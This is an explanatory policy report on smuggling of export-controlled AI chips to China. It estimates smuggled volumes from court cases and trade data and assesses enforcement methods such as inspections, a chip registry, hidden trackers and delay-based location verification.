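CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards, which implied around 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and some may count chips they can order from a supplier as stock.

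In another check by ChinaTalk, a colleague separately estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and got nearly the same total as the count of supply, about 2.8 million H100e including rented chips. But that total has an interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so wide that the two totals would still roughly agree if smuggling were half or double the estimate.

Some figures for China's total computing power include an estimate of smuggled chips, so they can't be used as a separate check on that estimate. Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to its database of chip owners on 30 April 2026, and later totals from that database include it.

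### What the December indictment changes

If Megaspeed's missing chips were among the Super Micro servers, the two largest entries in the case list would count some of the same chips twice. Epoch AI treated the entries as separate because Megaspeed and Company-1 seemed to be different companies and press reports named Nvidia and the server maker Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers.

The indictment of 8 December 2026 weakens the argument about suppliers. The Straits Times reports that prosecutors now allege Shuwei Shao bought Super Micro servers for Megaspeed and its customers. But Megaspeed and Company-1 still appear to be different companies.

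A common supplier does not mean the same chips were counted twice. The 50,000 missing chips are a shortfall in Megaspeed's own imports. Shao allegedly ordered through other companies to keep Megaspeed's name out of the transaction, so his servers probably never appeared among those imports. They are either part of the $2.5 billion already in the list or an addition to it. Liaw allegedly wanted to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. At eight chips per server, that would have been about 8,000 chips, or 20,000 H100e if they were all B200s, which is about 7 per cent of the case total.

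Even if the Megaspeed entry were a complete duplicate, removing it from the list would leave 171,000 H100e and lower the diversion estimate in the hand calculation above by only about 30 per cent.

An inventory could reveal much more than the indictment does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, the company has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. If independent inspectors found the missing 50,000 running in a data centre, the second-largest entry would have to be removed. Counting boxes would not be very convincing, though, given the alleged dummy servers at Company-1.

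Tom's Hardware also reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, or about 7,300 chips at eight per server. The $300 million California case against Greg Lui could add the equivalent of up to 12,000 H100s at $25,000 each, less any part of the money that was for gaming GPUs. Together these cases would raise the case total by at most about 7 per cent, and some of the chips may have moved after 2025. If three-quarters of the earlier smuggling is still hidden, more large cases should emerge as investigations finish. A long period without any would suggest that the assumed detection rate is too low, or that investigators are looking in the wrong places.

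### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on vendors or prosecutors. When one country exports goods to another, both normally record the trade. Juniewicz compared China's and Malaysia's records for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

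Smugglers have reason to declare their servers accurately to China but not to Malaysia. The trade is legal in China, so they have little to fear from customs there. In Malaysia an honest declaration could attract attention, and from July 2025 the export also needed a permit. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes how Malaysian officials in October 2026 intercepted servers falsely declared as electric components for onward shipment to another Asian country. If Chinese customs later recorded such goods as servers, the false declaration would produce this kind of gap between the two countries' trade records.

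There are also innocent explanations for the sixfold difference. Importing countries often record where goods were made, whereas exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore or Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia, but in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore or Hong Kong. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's exports at all. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these would add only a few per cent. "Servers" also covers ordinary machines with no AI chips, and machines with H20s, which China could buy freely until April 2025.

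If the whole $3.2 billion gap were controlled AI servers, with the same prices and mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. Adding this to the 660,000 could count many chips twice, because the alleged cases could include the same chips. Megaspeed, for example, ran data centres in Malaysia. But 180,000 H100e through one country is more than the 153,000 that remain from all the known cases after the discounts. Even if only half the gap is smuggling, the trade through Malaysia was large, which makes the lowest smuggling totals harder to believe.

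Juniewicz also wrote the April report for Epoch AI, so the researcher is not independent of the earlier estimate, but the customs data are.

### Shipments and university purchases

The individual transactions that C4ADS found in public records account for very little of the estimated trade. At $25,000 a chip, the 50 shipments it found to China and Hong Kong come to fewer than 550 chips. Together with the 56 chips bought by universities and research institutes, that is just over 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's total, though both counts are minimums.

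These records are more useful for identifying buyers. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) names the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute that signed a contract for four A100s with a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The universities were across the country, including in Beijing, Kunming and Xiamen.

Some of C4ADS's examples are not evidence of chip smuggling. Shanghai Maritime University was seeking two A800s and ten gaming cards, but had not yet awarded the contract. A purchase for Peking University's Health Science Centre consisted of network equipment, storage and a Huawei server. C4ADS includes it because the network equipment is also subject to American controls.

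A contract signed in 2025 does not show when the chips entered China. Nvidia could lawfully sell the A100 there until October 2022 and the A800 until October 2023, and a dealer could have kept some in stock or bought them from a company replacing its equipment. Buying and selling restricted chips is legal on the mainland, as South China Morning Post's *Tech war* noted in describing earlier purchases by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and others. Old stock is a much less plausible explanation for an H100, which was never freely sold in China, and it cannot explain a B200.

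### Whether smuggling defeats the controls

CNAS concluded that smuggling "significantly undermines" the American attempt to restrict China's access to advanced AI. It estimated that smuggled chips provided 1 to 40 per cent of the training computing power China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. The median for inference (running finished models) was 6 per cent. CNAS expected the smuggled share to grow after the United States restricted the H20.

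ChinaTalk's breakdown shows how smuggling compares with the other sources:

| Source of China's computing power | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

On these figures, smuggled chips provide a quarter of the computing power inside China, about as much as lawful imports. They may be more useful to developers than their share suggests, because Nvidia's chips have better software than Chinese ones. Of 22 notable models that CNAS counted as developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained with Chinese chips. The other 20 were not necessarily trained with smuggled chips, because their developers could still legally buy the A800, H800 or H20 for much of that time.

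The opposing argument is that the controls are meant to keep China behind the United States, and smuggling has not come close to closing the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* judged it unlikely that smuggling would supply the millions of chips needed to close it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

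Supply elsewhere is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, in the third quarter of 2026. That is three times the central estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025, and above the upper end of the interval. Unless smuggling grows as fast as worldwide production, smuggled chips' 3 per cent share of the world's computing power will shrink.

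In the six months to May 2026, companies asked the Commerce Department for permission to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. That is about seven times the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered in two years, though some requests may have been duplicates or inflated because companies expected cuts. Without the export controls, Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more chips than they got through smuggling, and at lower prices.

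Nvidia does not service smuggled hardware, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how much of that hardware Chinese companies can use in large clusters. Chips scattered among universities and small companies cannot easily train one large model together.

Even a small share of the smuggled chips could matter if one company had them all in one place. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, each equal to about one H100e. Just 1 per cent of the estimated smuggled total would be 6,600 H100e, more than three times as much. Smuggling on the estimated scale is too small to give China parity with the United States, but it could easily supply one or two leading Chinese laboratories. Knowing how the chips are distributed among buyers would be more useful for judging the controls than a more precise total, but none of the estimates shows this.

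## Inspections, records and a chip registry

Officials could do much more to check whether exported chips are still with the companies that bought them, without any change to the chips themselves. They could trace paperwork, visit data centres, inspect them by video or ask owners to send in particular chips. They would not need to look at every chip, since a few hundred random checks can reveal a large diversion. But they would need a list of where each chip should be, which BIS does not have.

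Avellar and Grunewald rate five such methods against three kinds of adversary: well-funded buyers linked to a state, companies that buy through fronts, and brokers whose business is supplying restricted customers. A "high" rating means all three would find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated smuggler could get around a method rated "medium", and a moderately resourced smuggler acting alone could defeat one rated "low". The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

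| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | In use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Paperwork | Similar methods |
| On-site inspection | High | Entry to the building | Yes |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Entry to install them | Similar methods |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Live video from staff | Similar methods |
| Short-notice return of named chips | High | The chip itself, for a few days | No |

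BIS could carry out any of these checks itself or accredit independent auditors to do them, though no such auditors exist yet.

### Tracing documents

A document check takes a random sample of chips and follows each one through its paperwork. The checker first compares the licence, purchase order, invoice, export declaration and the buyer's statement of use, looking for names, quantities or destinations that do not match. The checker then compares records of the journey, including the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the buyer's warehouse records. Certifiers of sustainable commodities already trace goods this way. BIS, an auditor or the exporter's compliance staff could do the work, and Avellar and Grunewald expect language models to handle much of the reading, which should keep the cost of checks low.

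Document checks would probably have missed the largest alleged diversion, because all the paperwork tracing the chips to Company-1 could have been genuine. Smugglers can also forge documents, and foreign resellers generally do not have to show their records to American auditors. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that these checks are most useful for confirming that American exporters and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

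### Visiting the site

Before an on-site inspection, the company hands over its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of its server racks, its delivery logs and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then count the machines, read the serial numbers on a random sample, and compare them with the company's equipment database and BIS's own records. They photograph what they find and file a report.

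Based on the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet against names supplied in advance, examine labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works. The last check is probably the most valuable, since a label is far cheaper to copy than a working server. For a stronger check, inspectors can request a cryptographic proof of identity from a running chip.

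Even without a list of serial numbers, inspectors who know that a company has bought many chips have good reason to investigate if its building has neither the space nor the power for them.

Avellar and Grunewald call inspections labour-intensive and would reserve them for high-risk exports, but they don't estimate the cost. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) puts the full cost of a BIS employee at about $300,000 a year. If an officer abroad makes around 135 checks a year, each check costs roughly $2,200 in staff time. A large data centre would take longer than the average check, and travel is extra, but even several times that amount is small compared with the value of the servers. The shortage of officers and the need for the host government's cooperation are bigger obstacles than the cost of a visit.

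The "high" rating assumes that the inspector is honest, turns up, and chooses which machines to open. Supermicro's August 2025 audit allegedly did not meet these conditions.

### Inspecting by video

Fixed cameras can monitor the chips between inspections, an idea Avellar and Grunewald take from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors some of that material with cameras in containers that reveal tampering. United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to confirm that no prohibited work took place there.

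In a data centre, each camera would hold a digital certificate proving which device had recorded the footage, and would stamp the video with the time and place. Each camera would also be in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it. An inspector could then check many sites in a day without travelling. However, the right equipment may be hard to buy. The IAEA's cameras are not on general sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the commercial model they thought most suitable records its location or the time.

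*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends cameras, because chips could leave a building between inspections. It proposes monitoring the exits too, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile factories under arms treaties. These proposals are for agreements between governments, in which the cheater might be a state with billions of dollars to spend, so a mid-sized cloud company in Malaysia probably needs less monitoring.

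In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building on a live call while the auditor gives directions, such as to go to a certain rack, open a server or read out a serial number. The auditor may also supply a code during the call and ask the employee to hold it up, which shows that the video is live. Walkthroughs suit sites where fixed cameras are impractical or where another check has raised suspicion.

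Avellar and Grunewald worry most about AI-generated video that replaces the real feed. Unpredictable instructions from the auditor make this harder, but that protection will probably weaken as real-time video generation improves. A simpler deception is to film dummy servers, which look much like real ones on camera, since the auditor cannot touch a label or lift a lid to check. The "medium" rating seems fair for both methods, and they work better as a follow-up to a physical inspection than as a replacement for one.

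### Asking for particular chips

Officials could have chips sent to them instead of travelling to inspect them. Under the CNAS proposal, BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a registry every two weeks and tell the owners to send in those chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours and delivery by an established courier to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would read each chip's identity, look for signs of tampering and check where the courier had collected it, then return it within a day or two. If a chip did not arrive, BIS could investigate the owner, send inspectors or bar the owner from buying more chips.

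A warehouse of replicas would do little to help an owner meet such a request, because the office would test the chip itself. Staff would still need training and equipment to recognise a different chip with the right label.

The deadline is less convincing. CNAS assumes that nobody could get a chip out of China in time without great difficulty or a high risk of detection. But Singapore is about four hours by air from southern China, and travellers have carried chips into China in their luggage. For each request, a diverter would have to find one particular chip in a working cluster, remove it and bring it back. This would be hard for someone who has sold the chips to strangers, but easier for a company that still controls them.

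Honest owners would lose the use of a chip for a few days unless BIS lent them a replacement. CNAS argued that data centre operators would barely notice, estimating that about 5 per cent of chips fail each year. On that estimate, an owner of 2,000 chips already replaces 100 a year, and the inspections would add one. Avellar and Grunewald cite a later study of 1,056 A100s and H100s that found a replacement rate of only 0.45 per cent, or nine chips in 2,000, but one more would still be a small addition. Inspections could be a greater nuisance in Nvidia's rack-sized Blackwell systems, where several chips share a liquid-cooled board and the owner would have to remove all of it.

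CNAS priced each inspection at $200, plus fixed costs of about $10.8 million a year for 33 staff, scanning equipment and a stock of spare chips. Because most of the cost is fixed, the average cost per inspection would fall from about $22,000 at 500 inspections a year to about $2,400 at 5,000. CNAS says a programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost $10–12 million, but actually inspecting that many would cost about $17 million, which is still only about 7 per cent of BIS's present budget. Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and this should cut the fixed costs.

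### How many chips to check

Suppose that a share *p* of the chips on a list is missing and an inspector picks *n* of them at random. The chance that any one pick is present is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them are present is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, 60 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Reaching the same chance when 1 per cent are missing takes about 300 checks. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for 95 per cent confidence is three divided by the missing share. The size of the stock hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000.

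CNAS wanted to detect 10,000 missing chips, which it took as the size of a large training cluster. If 1 million chips have been exported, that is 1 per cent of the stock, and 229 checks have a 90 per cent chance of revealing that some are missing. Repeating the checks every six months takes about 460 a year. The number of checks has to grow in proportion to the stock, because the same 10,000 chips are a smaller share of a larger stock. This works out at roughly one check a year for every 2,000 chips. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) had earlier suggested 5,000 inspections a year, at a cost of less than $5 million.

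The present stock is probably between the two sizes that CNAS considered. The world has about 20 million AI chips, and Epoch AI's figures imply that about 18 per cent of the computing power is outside both the United States and China. If chips are spread in the same way, about 3.6 million are outside the two countries, and checking one in 2,000 of them each year would mean 1,800 checks. BIS made about that many end-use checks for all goods in fiscal 2025.

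A smaller cluster can still matter. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and detecting that many missing from a list of 3.6 million would take around 8,000 checks a year. But Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers delivered about 466,000 chips in two years. If all of those were on the list, more than a tenth of the listed chips would be missing, and fewer than 30 random checks would probably find a missing one. BIS already has the staff for that, so the lack of a list is a bigger problem than the number of checks.

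The arithmetic depends on three assumptions.

- **The list is true.** Inspectors cannot pick a chip that nobody registered. Careless records cause the opposite problem. If 1 per cent of entries are out of date for innocent reasons, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms.
- **The choice is random.** The owner must have no say in which chips the inspectors pick. Chips in the same server usually disappear together, so checking all eight is worth little more than checking one.
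- **The owner has no time to bring in substitutes.** If convincing substitutes stand in for half of the missing chips, inspectors need twice as many checks. If substitutes stand in for all of them, no number of checks is enough.

The last assumption allegedly failed at Company-1, where trying to switch on one dummy would have revealed more than counting all 2,107 units did.

Random checks are also much better at catching companies that divert many chips than those that divert few. If inspectors checked one chip in 2,000 each year, a company with 10,000 chips would face about five checks. If it had sent half its chips to China, there would be a 97 per cent chance of inspectors finding at least one missing. A front company with ten servers, or 80 chips, would have only a 4 per cent chance of being checked in a given year. CNAS would therefore check risky buyers more often and trusted cloud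 companies less. It would also exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips while they remain a small part of the market. That exemption seems unwise because one known smuggling method is to place small orders through many shell companies.

### What a registry would hold

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and authorised location. Inspectors visiting a building would use it to find out which serial numbers to look for. It would also supply the serial numbers to select from for return requests, and the address to send each request to.

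Creating a chip's first entry in the registry is easy, because a few companies sell nearly all AI chips and already give each one a unique number. Keeping the record up to date after resale is harder. Schneider and colleagues propose requiring sellers to report second-hand sales and chips that are lost or destroyed. Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, data centre operators would register their chips, and each sale would require an update with the new owner and location. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes letting companies with a good track record trade without a licence for each transfer if they report every resale or move. It would also have officials verify that old chips are scrapped, so that nobody could report a chip as scrapped and then sell it.

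A smuggler will not report a shipment to China, so the registry will still list a diverted chip at its old address, and inspectors can check whether it is there. A registry would probably also make prosecution easier, since proving that a company failed to report a transfer should be simpler than proving what a seller knew about its customer's plans. If a registered chip turned up in China, investigators could use its number to identify the last declared owner.

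The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could create much of a chip registry with powers it already has. CNAS suggested granting export licences almost automatically if the exporter supplies the data, much as BIS already requires reports after shipments of certain high-performance computers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS rule that introduced licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, exempts American-owned buyers only if the exporter meets reporting requirements. If those reports identified individual chips and recorded their later moves, they could start a registry.

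CNAS thought a pilot, including the registry itself, might cost less than $1 million. That looks optimistic for an agency whose software could not alert managers to overdue checks. Avellar and Grunewald warn that covering re-exports would need cooperation from foreign companies and governments, some of which will refuse. Scher and Thiergart expect that registering the millions of chips now in use would be hard, but that tracking new ones, which come from fewer than 20 factories, would be much easier. Because AI chips age quickly, a registry limited to new exports could cover most of the computing power that matters within a few years, though it would not help locate chips already smuggled.

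### How much can already be traced

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that, even without a registry, outside researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million belong to unspecified Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. They think further work could identify many of these owners, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

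The figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which divides total sales among large buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. If Microsoft accounts for about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, for example, the method assigns it roughly a fifth of the chips. "Traced" therefore means attributed to an owner by estimate, and the 15.7 million chips were not followed individually by serial number. The traced share is high mainly because ownership is so concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

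Those companies are also the least likely to be fronts for smugglers. Epoch AI's estimate for China excludes smuggled chips, so most of them are probably among the 3.4 million chips with the weakest records.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is either. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15 per cent of the chips, although that project looked only for large sites.

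### Chips that nobody declares

A registry also has a weakness that the IAEA's nuclear inspections once had. Until the early 1990s, the agency relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities, which, according to Avellar and Grunewald, contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's clandestine nuclear weapons programme. It then began to use a much wider range of information about each country and to adapt its inspections accordingly.

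A company that registers 5,000 chips and keeps them all in place will pass every check, even if its owners run a second company that buys unregistered servers and sends them to China. Inspectors would need tips, customs data and company records to discover the second company.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but Koopmanschap and Barten say this is true only of large ones. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out from above. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Even a large data centre in China would be weak evidence of smuggling, because its chips could be Chinese-made or lawfully imported.

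### Trackers hidden in shipments

*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters article from August carried by Nation Thailand, reports that American authorities secretly put location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to go to China. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others in the server trade said they knew of it. Investigators have tracked export-controlled goods such as aircraft parts in this way for decades.

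The trackers were usually in the packaging of Dell and Supermicro servers. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities had used trackers or who installed them. BIS is typically involved in the tracking, and the FBI and Homeland Security's investigators sometimes are. Dell said it knew of no such government programme, and Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products.

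Trackers can supply evidence that other methods miss, because they work while servers are in boxes, which is when diversion usually happens. They can also show investigators the warehouse where someone repacked the goods. But some traders know to look for them, and one of Reuters' sources had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from servers. A tracker hidden in the original packaging also gets left behind when smugglers change the boxes.

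The law also limits tracking to particular cases. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* says that officials need a warrant or the company's consent, citing a 2012 Supreme Court ruling on GPS tracking. Officials can get a warrant for a suspicious shipment, but they are unlikely to get warrants for millions of chips whose owners are not suspected of anything.

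Officials track shipments they already suspect, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common smuggling is. Even if most of the tracked servers went to China, the smuggled share of all exports could be small. Random checks of chips in a registry could measure that share, but they would rarely catch a shipment that leaves for China a week after delivery, whereas a well-placed tracker might.

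## Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Smugglers can leave a hidden tracker behind with the packaging, and inspectors see only the chips in one building on one day. But once a chip is running and connected to a network, its owner can prove roughly where it is by having it answer a message quickly. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds cannot be in China. Researchers call this delay-based, or ping-based, location verification, after the "ping", a short message that engineers use to time a connection.

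The method can confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, but it cannot find a missing chip, because a smuggler can leave the message unanswered. Its usefulness against smuggling therefore depends largely on how officials treat chips that never reply.

### How the exchange works

The server that sends the message is a landmark, a trusted machine whose location the operator knows. An exchange has three steps:

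1. The landmark picks a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip.

The random number has to be new each time. Otherwise a smuggler could have the chip sign a batch of numbers in advance and store the signatures on a computer in Singapore, which would reply in the chip's place. The signature shows which chip replied, since nobody can produce it without the key. This proof of identity is called attestation, and newer AI chips can already provide it.

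*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an introductory study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, leaves open whether the chip or the landmark should start the exchange. It seems safer for the landmark to start, because the elapsed time is then measured entirely by a clock that the chip's owner does not control.

The messages contain nothing about the work the chip is doing. IAPS also stresses that the method would not allow invasive monitoring without the owner's cooperation. The owner makes a claim about the chip's location by letting it reply, and others can check that claim.

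### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, and the chip needs some time to sign, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

If the processing time is negligible, each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most about 100 km between the landmark and the chip. If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 km, an area that includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, even through a straight fibre.

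The landmark's operator should subtract from the measured delay only the shortest time in which the chip could sign its reply. If the operator allows 10 milliseconds for signing and the chip takes five, a dishonest owner could keep the chip up to 500 km outside the calculated circle. Subtracting nothing is safer still, although it makes the circle larger.

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre, and some financial traders use microwave links for that reason. To allow for this, an operator would count 150 km of distance for each millisecond of round trip. The 4-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 600 km of Singapore, and a reply from Shenzhen would still take more than 17 milliseconds.

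A slow reply does not show whether a chip is in China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip is within 4,000 km of the landmark, an area that includes both Singapore and Shenzhen. It could even be next door to the landmark on a congested network. The chip's owner can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows.

How fast a reply must be depends on how far the landmark is from China:

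| Landmark | Nearest part of China | Approximate distance | Slowest reply that rules out China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Tokyo | Jilin | 1,100 km | 11 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan | 800 km | 8 ms |
| Hanoi | Guangxi | 140 km | 1.4 ms |

Internet routes are seldom straight, so a legitimate chip's reply might easily take twice the minimum time. In that case, a landmark in Singapore could show that chips up to about 1,000 km away are outside China. That would cover Jakarta but not Bangkok, which would need its own landmark. Northern Vietnam is much harder because the landmark would have to be in the same city as the chip, and even a short delay while the chip signs its reply could use up all the time allowed. This difficulty matters in practice because C4ADS found shipments of restricted chips going through Vietnam.

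### Using several landmarks

Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be inside all of them. Suppose a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 2.5 milliseconds and to one in Kuala Lumpur in 2 milliseconds. It is within 250 km of Singapore and 200 km of Kuala Lumpur, which are about 310 km apart. The circles overlap in a narrow area around Malacca that includes a strip of Sumatra across the strait but neither city. More landmarks can reduce the area further if some of them get fast replies.

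Export enforcement often does not need this much precision. IAPS distinguishes finding a chip's location from showing only that it is outside China. It sees several unresolved difficulties with the first problem but says the second is probably worth solving on real chips as soon as possible. It estimates that delay-based methods can locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km, and it works through a case study of Japan and China using real ping data. Japan is relevant because Liaw allegedly wanted a Japanese company to order servers that were really for Megaspeed.

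An operator can get smaller areas by calibrating the system to normal internet speeds, but this gives up some security. If replies from southern China to Singapore usually take 40 milliseconds, the operator might treat a 30-millisecond reply as evidence that the chip is somewhere closer. IAPS warns that adversaries could use "dark fibre", spare cable with no other traffic, to avoid the congestion and detours that slow ordinary messages. A reply from Shenzhen that took 28 milliseconds would then pass the calibrated test. It would fail a test based on the speed of light in fibre, because a signal can travel 2,800 km and back in that time, which doesn't rule out Shenzhen. The operator can still use the calibrated estimate to decide whom to investigate, but needs the physical limit to clear an owner who might be cheating.

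### Why satellite positioning is unsuitable

GPS is far more precise, usually to between 3 and 100 metres. But a receiver needs a clear signal from the satellites, which it may not get inside a data centre. The larger problem is that the device works out and reports its own position, so whoever controls its surroundings can feed it false signals, for as little as $200 according to IAPS.

Phones can also find their position from nearby mobile masts and Wi-Fi routers, typically to within 50 to 500 metres in a city. AI chips would usually need at least an added antenna to do this, and they would then depend on public equipment with a poor security record. An internet address is also weak evidence, because an owner can route traffic through another country. IAPS thinks such methods may be good enough for a company that is very worried about getting caught, but not for one with a strong reason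 to cheat. The delay of a chip's reply places it only within a 400 km circle, but this is more useful against a smuggler because it is hard to fake.

### What it would take to build

Avellar and Grunewald describe three steps. First, the chip's manufacturer would issue an update to the chip's firmware, or low-level software, giving each chip a secret key in protected storage and a narrow channel for answering landmarks. The manufacturer would then set up landmarks in or near the main data-centre hubs. After that, BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to run the check.

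They estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, citing IAPS for both figures. The IAPS study itself gives a lower total of less than $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years. Its figure may be lower because it covers a limited system rather than a permanent worldwide network. IAPS suggests that chip companies begin with chips at particularly high risk of diversion.

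Even $12.5 million would buy only about 500 H100s. If the network served the roughly 3.6 million AI chips outside the United States and China, it would cost $0.70 to $3.50 per chip per year. These figures cover software and servers but not investigations of chips that fail the check.

A separate design document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and calls the system "practical, implementable". But Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. Getting every owner to connect its chips is harder than handling the volume of messages, which should not be an obstacle. If each of 3.6 million chips answered once a day, the network would handle about 42 exchanges a second, a light load for a few ordinary servers.

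### What the tests have shown

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of this method has already worked on Nvidia H100s. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also cites this demonstration as evidence that the technology is ready. The demonstration shows that chips already in use can take part in such an exchange, which matters because new hardware would take years to spread. But it was run by people who wanted the system to work, so it provides little evidence of how the system would perform against an owner trying to defeat it.

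A test in June 2026 gives a better idea of the method's precision. For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented GPUs from cloud providers and tried to confirm the machines' locations. They timed messages between each machine and public servers or measurement devices at known places, and used the fastest reply from each place to draw a circle around it. They then checked whether a set of false locations fell outside the area where the circles overlapped.

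| Machine | Landmarks used | Radius of the smallest circle | Result | False sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Placed only to within a continent | 9 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |

The Sofia test wrongly accepted Reykjavik as a possible location. Its published results list only ten false sites, so the actual score may be nine out of ten false sites rejected. Either way, the test would be of little use against smuggling, because a circle with a radius of 3,168 km around Singapore includes Shenzhen. The other two tests did better because they used many more landmarks, some of them close to the machine. The B200's nearest landmark, for example, got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds.

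These results come from cooperative machines. In the B200 test, the landmarks timed replies from an open network port on the server, and the chip did not sign anything. The researchers instead identified each GPU by tiny differences in the speed of its memory. A real system would have to wait for the chip's signature, so its circles might be larger.

One of the 169 landmarks that answered in the B200 test reported a reply faster than light could have travelled from its registered location. Its owner had presumably moved it or entered the wrong location, and the researchers discarded it because it contradicted the others. An enforcement system would need to know its landmarks' locations with more certainty than a public volunteer network can offer.

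### Nvidia's fleet software

ForkLog's *Nvidia to Track Chips Amid Smuggling Allegations to China* (2025) recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had developed technology to verify the location of its chips. Nvidia confirmed that it was working on the feature. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the feature estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, and it was due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

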